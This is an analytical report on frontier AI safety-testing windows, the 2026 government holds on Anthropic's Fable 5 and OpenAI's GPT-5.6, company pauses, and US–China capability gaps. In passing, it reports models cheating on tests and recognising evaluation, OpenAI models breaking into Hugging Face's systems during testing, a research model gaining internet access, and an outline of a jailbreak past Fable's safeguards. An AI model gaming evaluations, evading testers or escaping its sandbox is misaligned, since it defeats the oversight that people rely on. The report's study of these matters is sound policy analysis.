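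| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The whole campaign of outside testing for GPT-4 seems to have lasted six or seven months. OpenAI began recruiting experts in August 2022 but did not say how long any of them had the model. The GPT-4o figure is also an inference, from testing that ran from early March to late June 2024. For o3 and o4-mini, the system card gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks, which probably agree, since 15 working days make three weeks. METR confirms that its access to GPT-5 began four weeks before the release.

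Much of the drop from months to days in the table comes from comparing different kinds of test. The experts who tried out GPT-4 probed it by hand, while METR runs a prepared set of tasks. METR's testing windows haven't shortened steadily. They were 6 to 12 days in 2024, a week in early 2025, three to four weeks that spring and summer, and two weeks in November. The UK institute's windows did get shorter, from about a week to three working days, but that trend covers only three models.

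The list also includes only models for which someone published a duration. Google, for example, said only that outside groups had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". The listed models may not be typical, miclchen warns.

METR (2026) describes unusually deep access to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI previewed on 26 June 2026. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw reasoning, though OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR published on the day of the preview, so it must have done the work before the government hold on the model began.

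By late 2026 the idea of a testing window was becoming less useful for some testers. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture what it calls employee-like access. Evaluators working inside the company can start testing before a model is finished, and the system card does not have to record when they began.

### Why a testing window is not a delay

Like a review clock, a testing window can overlap entirely with preparations for the launch. In the documented cases, launches don't seem to have waited for outside testers. Anthropic described the UK institute's access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it would have needed much longer to develop the experiments,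 and Anthropic launched without one. If the launch had required Apollo's assessment, it would have had to wait. The launch date probably determined how long the testers had.

Testing can also continue after launch. The experts who tested GPT-4o kept working for about six weeks after its public release, so that part of their work cannot have delayed the release.

Developers can reduce the delay by giving testers an early version of the model, but that version may differ from the one the public gets. METR, for example, tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that benchmark results from before fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, may not be informative. Requiring tests of the final version would give better evidence but leave less opportunity to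 test while development continues.

### How much time testers say they need

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. AEF-1, another 2025 standard, also gives 20 business days, but only for substantially novel systems, where it says evaluators often need that long.

Of the models in the table launched since the code came out, only GPT-5 was available to outside testers for the code's standard 20 business days, or four weeks, before release. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release on 7 August, and delivered preliminary results on 1 August. Outside testers had three business days with Claude Opus 4.6. The shorter windows aren't necessarily breaches of the code, because a developer's own staff may have tested the model for longer than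 any outsider.

The Frontier Model Forum gives shorter times. It expects developers to finish mostly automated comparisons with earlier models within days, and says these are often sufficient for a model that is only slightly better than the last. For models close to a dangerous ability, the usual method is to test for particular skills whose absence would otherwise stop an attacker, such as the laboratory technique a novice would need to make a biological weapon. That takes a few days to a couple of weeks after testers receive the model, and longer if the first results are worrying.

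The two sets of figures describe different work. The forum's report leaves out outside assessments and tests of whether safeguards hold, which take extra time. A company's own staff also know the model and can prepare their tests in advance. Developers benefit from a short estimate and evaluators from a long one. A reasonable estimate is a week or two for a modest upgrade and about four weeks for a large gain in ability.

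A third method, threat simulation, would take much longer. Testers might ask novices to carry out a safe version of an attack's main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how many in each group succeed. The forum calls these studies extremely resource-intensive and suggests running them periodically instead of for every release. If a law required a new study for each model, the four-week estimate would be far too low.

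### Why tests run slowly

In July 2026 some testers said they now got days with a model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They also described problems that more time would only partly solve.

Researchers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how many requests it accepts. Suppose a set of tests needs 100,000 requests and the connection accepts 20 a minute. One group alone would need about three and a half days. If four groups each run the full set and share the connection equally, each needs about two weeks, so none can finish in a seven-day window. The developer could remove this delay in an afternoon by raising the cap.

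The length of a test also depends on computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of subjects. That work would take about three days with 10,000 such chips and a month with 1,000. An outside group with 100 would need more than nine months. So a test that takes a nonprofit a month may take the model's developer three days.

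Good test material is expensive too. One evaluation company needed unpublished software flaws, so that a model could not have read about them, and a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models have also begun to cheat on tests and to recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the results harder to interpret. Chan attributes most of the other problems to the tests being voluntary. Companies choose which testers to let in, so testers have to stay on good terms with them and can't easily demand more time.

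Some evaluators think safety tests come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that a capable model with bad goals could cause harm during training or internal tests, before any release. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during safety testing. That incident, which prompted this discussion, fits his point. The Frontier Model Forum partly agrees. It says developers can wait until close to release to check whether amateurs could misuse a model, because amateurs can only use a model that is widely available, but that a model able to act alone or deceive its testers may be dangerous earlier.

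Moving tests into the training period could shorten release delays, because much of the work would be done before launch. But requiring developers to pause training until each test was complete would delay research.

### The order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was the first federal attempt to set a time limit on the government's own testing of AI models. It directed agencies to design a voluntary programme through which a developer could give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to be covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order states that it creates no licence or permit requirement.

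The 30-day period is a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). Trump declined to sign the earlier version on 21 May, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, PBS reported. None of the accounts of the change includes evidence of how long the tests take, so the figure is better evidence of what the industry would accept than of what testers need.

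The public could wait longer than 30 days for a model. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, points out that the period ends when the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, and general release usually comes later. But 30 days is a maximum, the developer can finish its own tests in that time, and the order has no penalty for a company that refuses to take part.

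### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use and Mythos has fewer, for a small group of cybersecurity defenders. On Friday 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls instead to bar foreigners from both (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

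Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models already on sale could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic has an interest in these findings, though rivals and researchers could easily check them.

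During the hold, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with officials and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong. But the new classifier caused more false alarms during ordinary coding, and CyberScoop expected it to also make Fable harder to use for defending computer systems.

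Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 US companies and agencies regained access to Mythos in the last week of June, after the government's approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. The hold therefore lasted 14 days for the approved organisations and 19 for the public. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) gives 18 days because it counts only to 30 June.

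The public lost 19 days of use of a model it already had. It is less clear how much research time Anthropic lost. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and an AI company may employ many of them. Anthropic wrote that it had suspended access for all users, but did not say whether its own foreign researchers could still work with the models. If they could not, an order aimed at customers also slowed work on the next model.

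The 19 days were probably due in part to the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's method would score low on the first measure, and officials using such a scale might have settled the matter in days. Makers of the first medical device of a new kind waited longer for approval for a similar reason.

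### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to Mythos's.

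OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June and released the model generally on 9 July. This is the best-documented release delay because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said what OpenAI had originally planned. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post in which he wrote that the preview was happening "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". If that is accurate, the hold delayed general release by 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had predicted to his staff, but did not delay access for approved customers.

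OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" attacking its own safeguards before the preview. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that it then planned two more weeks of tests by people before the general launch. If OpenAI meant to open the model to everyone on 26 June, these tests can't have been a condition of the original launch. They fitted inside the hold, so adding two weeks of testing to 13 days of hold to get a month's delay would count the same days twice.

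CAISI did further tests during the hold, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Axios reported no finding that led OpenAI to change the model. The government's intervention produced a new safeguard for Fable, but its visible result for GPT-5.6 was that officials had more time to review the model. The request concerned customers, so OpenAI's own researchers could presumably keep using the model, which would mean that only its release was delayed.

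The White House disputes that it approved anything. An official told Axios that testing is voluntary and that companies alone decide when to release their models. Critics call the arrangement informal licensing, and one of them, the former White House adviser Dean Ball, complains that it has no consistent rules. As a result, there is no official start or end date from which to measure delay. The administration reportedly finished its programme for testing models in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the next hold would last as long.

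Neither hold followed the procedure in the June order, because the programme did not yet exist. If OpenAI had used the full 30 days and then a partner phase as long as its 13-day preview, the public would have waited 43 days from the day the government received the model. The delay would have been shorter if the government had received the model before OpenAI was ready to launch, which is plausible because officials had previewed GPT-5.6 before they asked for the limit.

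### Pauses that companies chose

No government asked for the longest delay on record. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed some of their own work. The table lists what they have announced.

| Company | What it held back | When | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, a later stage of training | Announced 18 August | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
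| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Until safeguards improve |
| Anthropic | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | Announced 30 November | Not given |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least 6 weeks |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | Trial announced 30 November | 14 days |

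OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company gave the dates in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), and Axios had reported the earlier pause in August. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The pauses are over, but the reviews will apply to every future model.

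Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to the passage of Amodei's essay reprinted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) mistakenly describes it as a delay to a release. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports a separate decision to pause general release. Anthropic made that decision because the classifiers that catch misuse were not yet good enough, and it gave no end date.

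Anthropic delayed training to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay, and that it could continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

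A six-week pause in pretraining may delay the next model by less than six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. If so, part of the pause would have happened regardless. Another commenter replied that faking a pause would be a serious deception that an employee would probably expose. Both could be right, since a company can sincerely pause at a time when doing so causes little delay.

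The delay could also be longer than six weeks. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, so those teams will be smaller when pretraining starts. Investors didn't seem worried, as the shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement, but the price could have moved for other reasons, including rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking.

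The 14-day wait is shorter but may matter more over time because it recurs with every model that advances the frontier. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will wait two weeks after training such a model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

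No rule required any of these delays, so they don't belong in an estimate of how much compliance slows development. They were responses to risk, though Amodei also presents Anthropic's steps as a demonstration of the law he is asking for.

These pauses do show how long it can take to fix a problem once it is found. A test that finds nothing causes a delay at most as long as the test itself, but a test that finds a weakness also adds the time needed to fix it. Anthropic needed about two weeks to build and check a classifier against one jailbreak, and it has allowed at least six weeks to improve security and alignment before the next training run. Drug companies face the same kind of delay when the FDA turns down an application.

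### Gaps in the record

Two holds and about a dozen testing windows are too few to establish a typical delay. Both holds fell within a single month, concerned hacking ability, and happened before the government had settled its procedure. They also provide no evidence about models that officials tested and let through without comment. Of the 40-odd evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026, miclchen found a published length for only two, about a week each for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

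The companies' own testing is even harder to observe from outside. OpenAI's "multiple weeks" for GPT-5.6 has no start date, and companies generally treat the time between finishing a model and launching it as a trade secret. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable's safeguards in the month before its launch by borrowing staff from other teams. That may have slowed those teams, but no public dates show whether it did.

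To measure the delay properly, a researcher would need the dates when the developer finished the model, when the testers received it and when they reported, along with the planned and actual launch dates. Public documents usually give the date the testers received the model and the actual launch date. The planned launch date matters most and is the easiest to misstate, because a company that dislikes a rule can claim afterwards that it was ready to launch sooner. Regulators could solve this by asking developers to file a planned launch date confidentially when the tests begin.

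## How far ahead the leading AI developers are

How much a delay of two weeks or two months matters in competition depends on a developer's lead, meaning how long before its nearest rival it reaches a given ability. Estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 range from about five weeks to ten months, and most fall between four and seven months. The leading American companies are much closer to each other, sometimes only weeks apart.

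### Counting the months

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a statistical method to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is, so a model can get a score without taking every test.

To measure China's lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and counts how long American models have been ahead of it. Epoch treats scores within one point as equal and averages the gap over every day since 2023. At the end of 2025, for example, the best Chinese score was about 145, from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. American models had been ahead of that score since 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 with a score of about 147, so the gap was eight and a half months.

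Epoch AI's seven-month average covers 2023 to December 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months over that period. It was longest early on, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024. The gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops suddenly, so an average over a long period is more reliable than a figure taken on the day of a launch.

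These figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A policymaker may care more about how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, but estimating that requires a forecast.

### Open-weight models in 2026

Several recent estimates compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which only the developer can run. This is close to comparing China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed.

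From January to late May 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, up slightly from three months in its earlier estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025. The four-month figure is not directly comparable with the seven-month gap for Chinese models, because Epoch used a more lenient rule for it. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of simulated re-runs of the data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the gap was six months.

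*How far behind are open models?*, by the team that runs the WeirdML coding test, uses a different method and covers 17 tests. For each test, it sets a series of scores, such as 50 and 55 percent, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. Open models were four to six months behind on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private tests. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since.

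The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models is narrowing. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

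### Whether Kimi K3 closed the gap

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far, and some commentators said the American lead had ended. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of how well models build web pages. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, as quoted in flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

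Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, rated Kimi K3 as comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind the two newest American models. Opus 4.8 had come out seven weeks before. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's.

Epoch's index is a better guide to general ability than the Artificial Analysis index. According to scaling01, 58 percent of that index comes from tests of agentic tasks and short coding problems, which are Kimi K3's strengths. But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that the model solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, while some American models solved close to 90 percent.

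Two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, reached a similar conclusion about hacking in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. It never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The two bodies didn't convert these results into a lead in months.

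The four-to-five-month figure is uncertain. Epoch had not yet scored Kimi K3, so scaling01 calculated a score from early results, with a margin of error of a few points either way. Given that margin and Epoch's scores for American models in May, the gap could be about three to seven months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the gap was six months, and at least four.

Later releases have not shown China narrowing the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch's index. GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed that level exactly six months earlier, StanislavKrym noted in a comment on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026). By early December no Chinese model was in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, compared with a gap of four points in January.

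| Who trails whom | Date | Gap in months | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American | 2023 to 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed, public tests | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 | WeirdML team |
| Open models behind closed, private tests | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 | WeirdML team |
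| GLM-5.2 behind closed models, hacking | June 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, Epoch's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Epoch's index | October 2026 | 6 | StanislavKrym |

### Why the estimates disagree

Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by failing to remove the questions from their training data. The WeirdML team think this explains much of the difference between public and private results, and suspect the gap is even larger on real work. But some private results probably overstate the gap. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty setup there can lower the models' scores. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. Nobody has measured how much these biases affect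 the results.

The measured gap also depends on when counting starts. The WeirdML team count from when a closed model first reaches a score, whereas Epoch counts from when closed models move beyond that score. If the best closed model stays at the same level for three months, the WeirdML method gives a gap three months longer.

A gap in scores is also different from a gap in time, though headlines often treat them alike. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall at 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. Neither figure shows how many months behind China is, because a model can gain three points in a week or in half a year.

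The 18-point gap in December needs the same caution. Artificial Analysis had changed its index to give more weight to questions that aren't public, which probably accounts for part of the increase since January. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. At that unusually fast pace, American developers would have gained all 18 points in about three months.

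All of these estimates leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, but the public got nothing comparable until Fable 5 on 9 June, three and a half months later. If Chinese companies release their models sooner after finishing them, the real American lead is longer than the measured one. The difference may be less than three and a half months, because Chinese companies must also test and register their models before release, and the early version of Mythos may have been weaker than the one Anthropic described in April.

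### The gap between American companies

The scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in May 2026 allow the same calculation for American companies. Between 18 November 2025 and 5 March 2026, Google and OpenAI each took the top score from the other twice, leaving OpenAI ahead. From October 2025 to late May 2026, none of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was more than about three and a half months behind the leader. Anthropic had been further behind in September 2025, with a best score that OpenAI had passed more than five months earlier.

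These gaps can change within a day. On 23 November 2025, Anthropic was 15 weeks behind because OpenAI's GPT-5 had passed Anthropic's best score on 7 August. On 24 November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which matched GPT-5's score. Google had passed that score only on 18 November, so Anthropic's gap fell to six days.

By late May 2026, Google and Anthropic were both about 12 weeks behind OpenAI by this measure. But the measure leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners in April. scaling01 estimated its score at 161, higher than that of any model OpenAI had released by then, so Anthropic was probably ahead.

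If a two-month delay affected only one of these companies, that company could therefore lose first place at home, but the delay would use up only a third of a six-month lead over China.

### How followers catch up

Companies trying to catch up need computing power, skilled researchers and knowledge of the leaders' methods, and can also learn from the leaders' released models. Chinese companies are weakest in computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the American advantage in computing power over China as a whole at about nine to one, and considers this more important than a research lead of a few months. Companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so having less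 of it slows the search for new methods as well as the training of large models.

The leaders also have an advantage in talent. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. But researchers move in both directions and take their knowledge with them.

Copying a published or rumoured method is faster than inventing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. DeepSeek's R1 matched several of the test scores of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, after 4.3 months. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it, which Epoch assumes might take three months. The leaders can use that time to move further ahead.

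A follower's biggest shortcut is distillation, or training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch thinks it can cut the computing power needed several-fold, though not tenfold. Developers trained smaller models on about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text) of R1's answers, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Smaller students perform worse. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a student of almost the same size scored 62 percent, and a far smaller one scored 34 percent.

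Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a release delay can slow the follower too. The best evidence comes from the leaders' efforts to block distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter said that American companies' safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. The report also suggests that computing power matters at least as much. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if new American rules cut off its access to chips in overseas data centres.

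Holding back a single model would probably slow followers less than these safeguards do, because followers could distil from a rival American company's model instead. They should slow most if all the leading companies hold back at once. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that policymakers should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. The answer depends on how much of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and how much from American models and smuggled chips. If most of it is homegrown, Chinese companies would continue at nearly the same speed while the Americans waited.

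## What safety testing would cost in months of lead

A 20-business-day safety test before release would probably delay a frontier model's public release by about three weeks, or roughly an eighth of a six-month lead over China. The developer would lose that time only once, provided it could keep building its next model during the test. If research had to stop too, the developer would lose more than two months of progress every year. Both estimates come from a simple calculation in which several inputs are guesses.

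### The sum and its inputs

Release delay = (1 − overlap share) × gate length + waiting time + chance of a serious finding × time to fix it

The gate length is how long the required test takes. The overlap share is the fraction of that time the developer would have spent preparing the launch anyway. Waiting time is the time the rule adds before and after the test, such as time spent putting together a file, queuing for a tester or waiting for officials to reply. The last term is the average time per model spent fixing flaws. If one model in four has a flaw that takes 14 days to fix and the rest need no fix, the average is 3.5 days.

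The results below appear with and without that last term, because the fix is needed whether or not a test reveals the flaw. A developer that found the flaw by itself would have needed the same two weeks. One that never found it would have launched a dangerous product on time, and few people would count the time saved as a benefit of having no test. The time spent on a fix counts as delay caused by the rule only when the finding is wrong or trivial. If Anthropic's account is right, the jailbreak behind the 19-day hold on Fable 5 was such a case.

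| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap share | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Waiting time | 0 days | 7 days | 13 days |
| Chance of a serious finding | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Time to fix it | 14 days | 14 days | 42 days |

The overlap share is the weakest input, because developers don't publish when their models were ready. The low case fits the documented launches, which do not seem to have waited for outside testers. The high case assumes the developer could have launched on the day the test began. GPT-5.6's limited preview lasted 13 days. The central figure of a week is a guess.

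The 25 percent comes from medicine, where about a quarter of the priority drugs submitted in fiscal 2024 have not won approval in the first round. The 50 percent reflects the two government holds of 2026, one of which led to a new safeguard. Officials intervened in those two cases because they were already worried, so the true rate is probably lower. The 14 days are the time Anthropic spent on that safeguard, and the 42 days are the length of its pretraining delay.

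The test takes 20 business days, or 28 calendar days. In the central case, half of that time overlaps with launch preparation, so the test itself delays the launch by 14 days. The week of waiting adds 7 days and the average fix adds 3.5, for a total delay of 24.5 days.

The longer a test takes, the smaller the share of it that can run during launch preparation. A developer with two weeks of preparation can fit in half of a four-week test, but only about a twentieth of a ten-month one. Each week of testing that lawmakers require beyond those two weeks delays the launch by a week.

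### Gates in series and in parallel

The effect on a lead also depends on how often the delay recurs. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months, and a one-month test must end before it may start work on the next. Each cycle then lasts five months, so the company completes 2.4 models a year instead of three. That shortfall of 0.6 models equals 2.4 months of work at the original pace. After two years the company is almost five months behind where it would have been without the tests. A rival that started six months behind and kept the original pace would catch up after two and a half years.

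If the company can start the next model while testers examine the last one, every launch comes a month late, but launches are still four months apart, so the delay does not grow. Testing then runs in parallel with research, rather than in series as in the first case.

In general, adding a stop of *d* months to each development cycle of *c* months delays progress by 12 × *d* ÷ (*c* + *d*) months a year. The delay is greater when cycles are shorter. A one-month stop delays progress by 1.7 months a year with a six-month cycle and by four months a year with a two-month cycle. Many real rules would hold up only part of the work on the next model. If only a quarter of that work depends on the model under test, a one-month stop is in effect a week long, and with a four-month cycle the delay is about 0.7 months a year.

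Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect, but even twice that figure would be at most about 15 percent of the six weeks.

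The money and staff that compliance requires add little delay. If compliance takes 1 percent of a developer's resources, as the insiders whom Scott Alexander consulted suggested, and progress falls in proportion, the developer loses 0.12 months a year, or under four days. That is an upper limit as long as the company can spread the work, because staff and computing power each account for only part of progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. In that model, losing 1 percent of researchers alone would delay progress by two days a year, and losing 1 percent of computing power alone would delay it by slightly less.

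The delay also depends on where the computing power for tests comes from. In a model by the economist Li Gan, a developer that takes it from research delays every capability, while one that takes it from customers delays none (Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Those customers get slower or scarcer service.

### Carrying over the drug and environmental evidence

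Supporters of FDA-style testing rarely say which feature of drug review they would copy, and the choice can change the delay by a factor of twenty.

A standard drug review takes 12.5 to 14 percent of development time. The same share of a four-to-six-month model cycle is 15 to 26 calendar days, slightly less than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. A review that kept its full ten months would last longer than two model cycles, and the 2.2 years of a typical impact statement would last longer than six.

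The share is the better guide when the regulator can choose its own timetable and speed up the work by spending more. Drug review meets the first condition, since FDA reviews mostly take as long as their target times. AI testing meets the second, since most of the tests run on computers and would finish sooner with more chips or a higher cap on requests. But the share only shows how much delay lawmakers would accept if they treated AI models like medicines, not how long a good test takes.

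The absolute length is the better guide for processes that run at human or legal speed. A court doesn't rule sooner because the product in dispute will be out of date in four months. Novices in a study of biological weapons need time to learn laboratory technique, however quickly the model answers their questions. If a law copied the FDA's deadlines, they would be just as long for AI as they are for medicines.

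A right to sue could therefore delay releases more than the test itself. Suppose a law requires a 20-business-day test and lets outsiders challenge the result in court. Suppose also that opponents sue over 28 percent of models and each suit lasts 19 months, as with large public works. If every suit blocked the release, lawsuits would add 5.3 months on average and raise the central estimate of the delay from 0.7 months to six, which is the whole lead over China. If developers could release a model unless a judge blocked it, and judges did so in 28 percent of suits, roughly the rate under NEPA, lawsuits would add only about 1.5 months.

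### Five rules compared with the leads

The table gives the delay in months for one model, except in the row on the 60-to-90-day wait, which gives lost research progress. Figures in brackets include the average time for fixes. The last column uses the series formula with a four-month cycle to show how much each rule would slow development if all work on the next model also had to stop.

| Rule | Low | Central | High | Progress lost per year if research stops |
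|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-business-day test | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.7 (0.8) | 1.3 (2.0) | 2.2 |
| 30-day government window | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.7 (0.8) | 1.4 (2.1) | 2.4 |
| 60-to-90-day wait before research use | 0.5 a year | 2 in total | 5 in total | 4 to 5 |
| Drug-style approval | 0.5 (0.5) | 10 (11) | 17 (20) | 9 |
| Environmental-style review with lawsuits | 0.8 | 31 | 58 | 11 |

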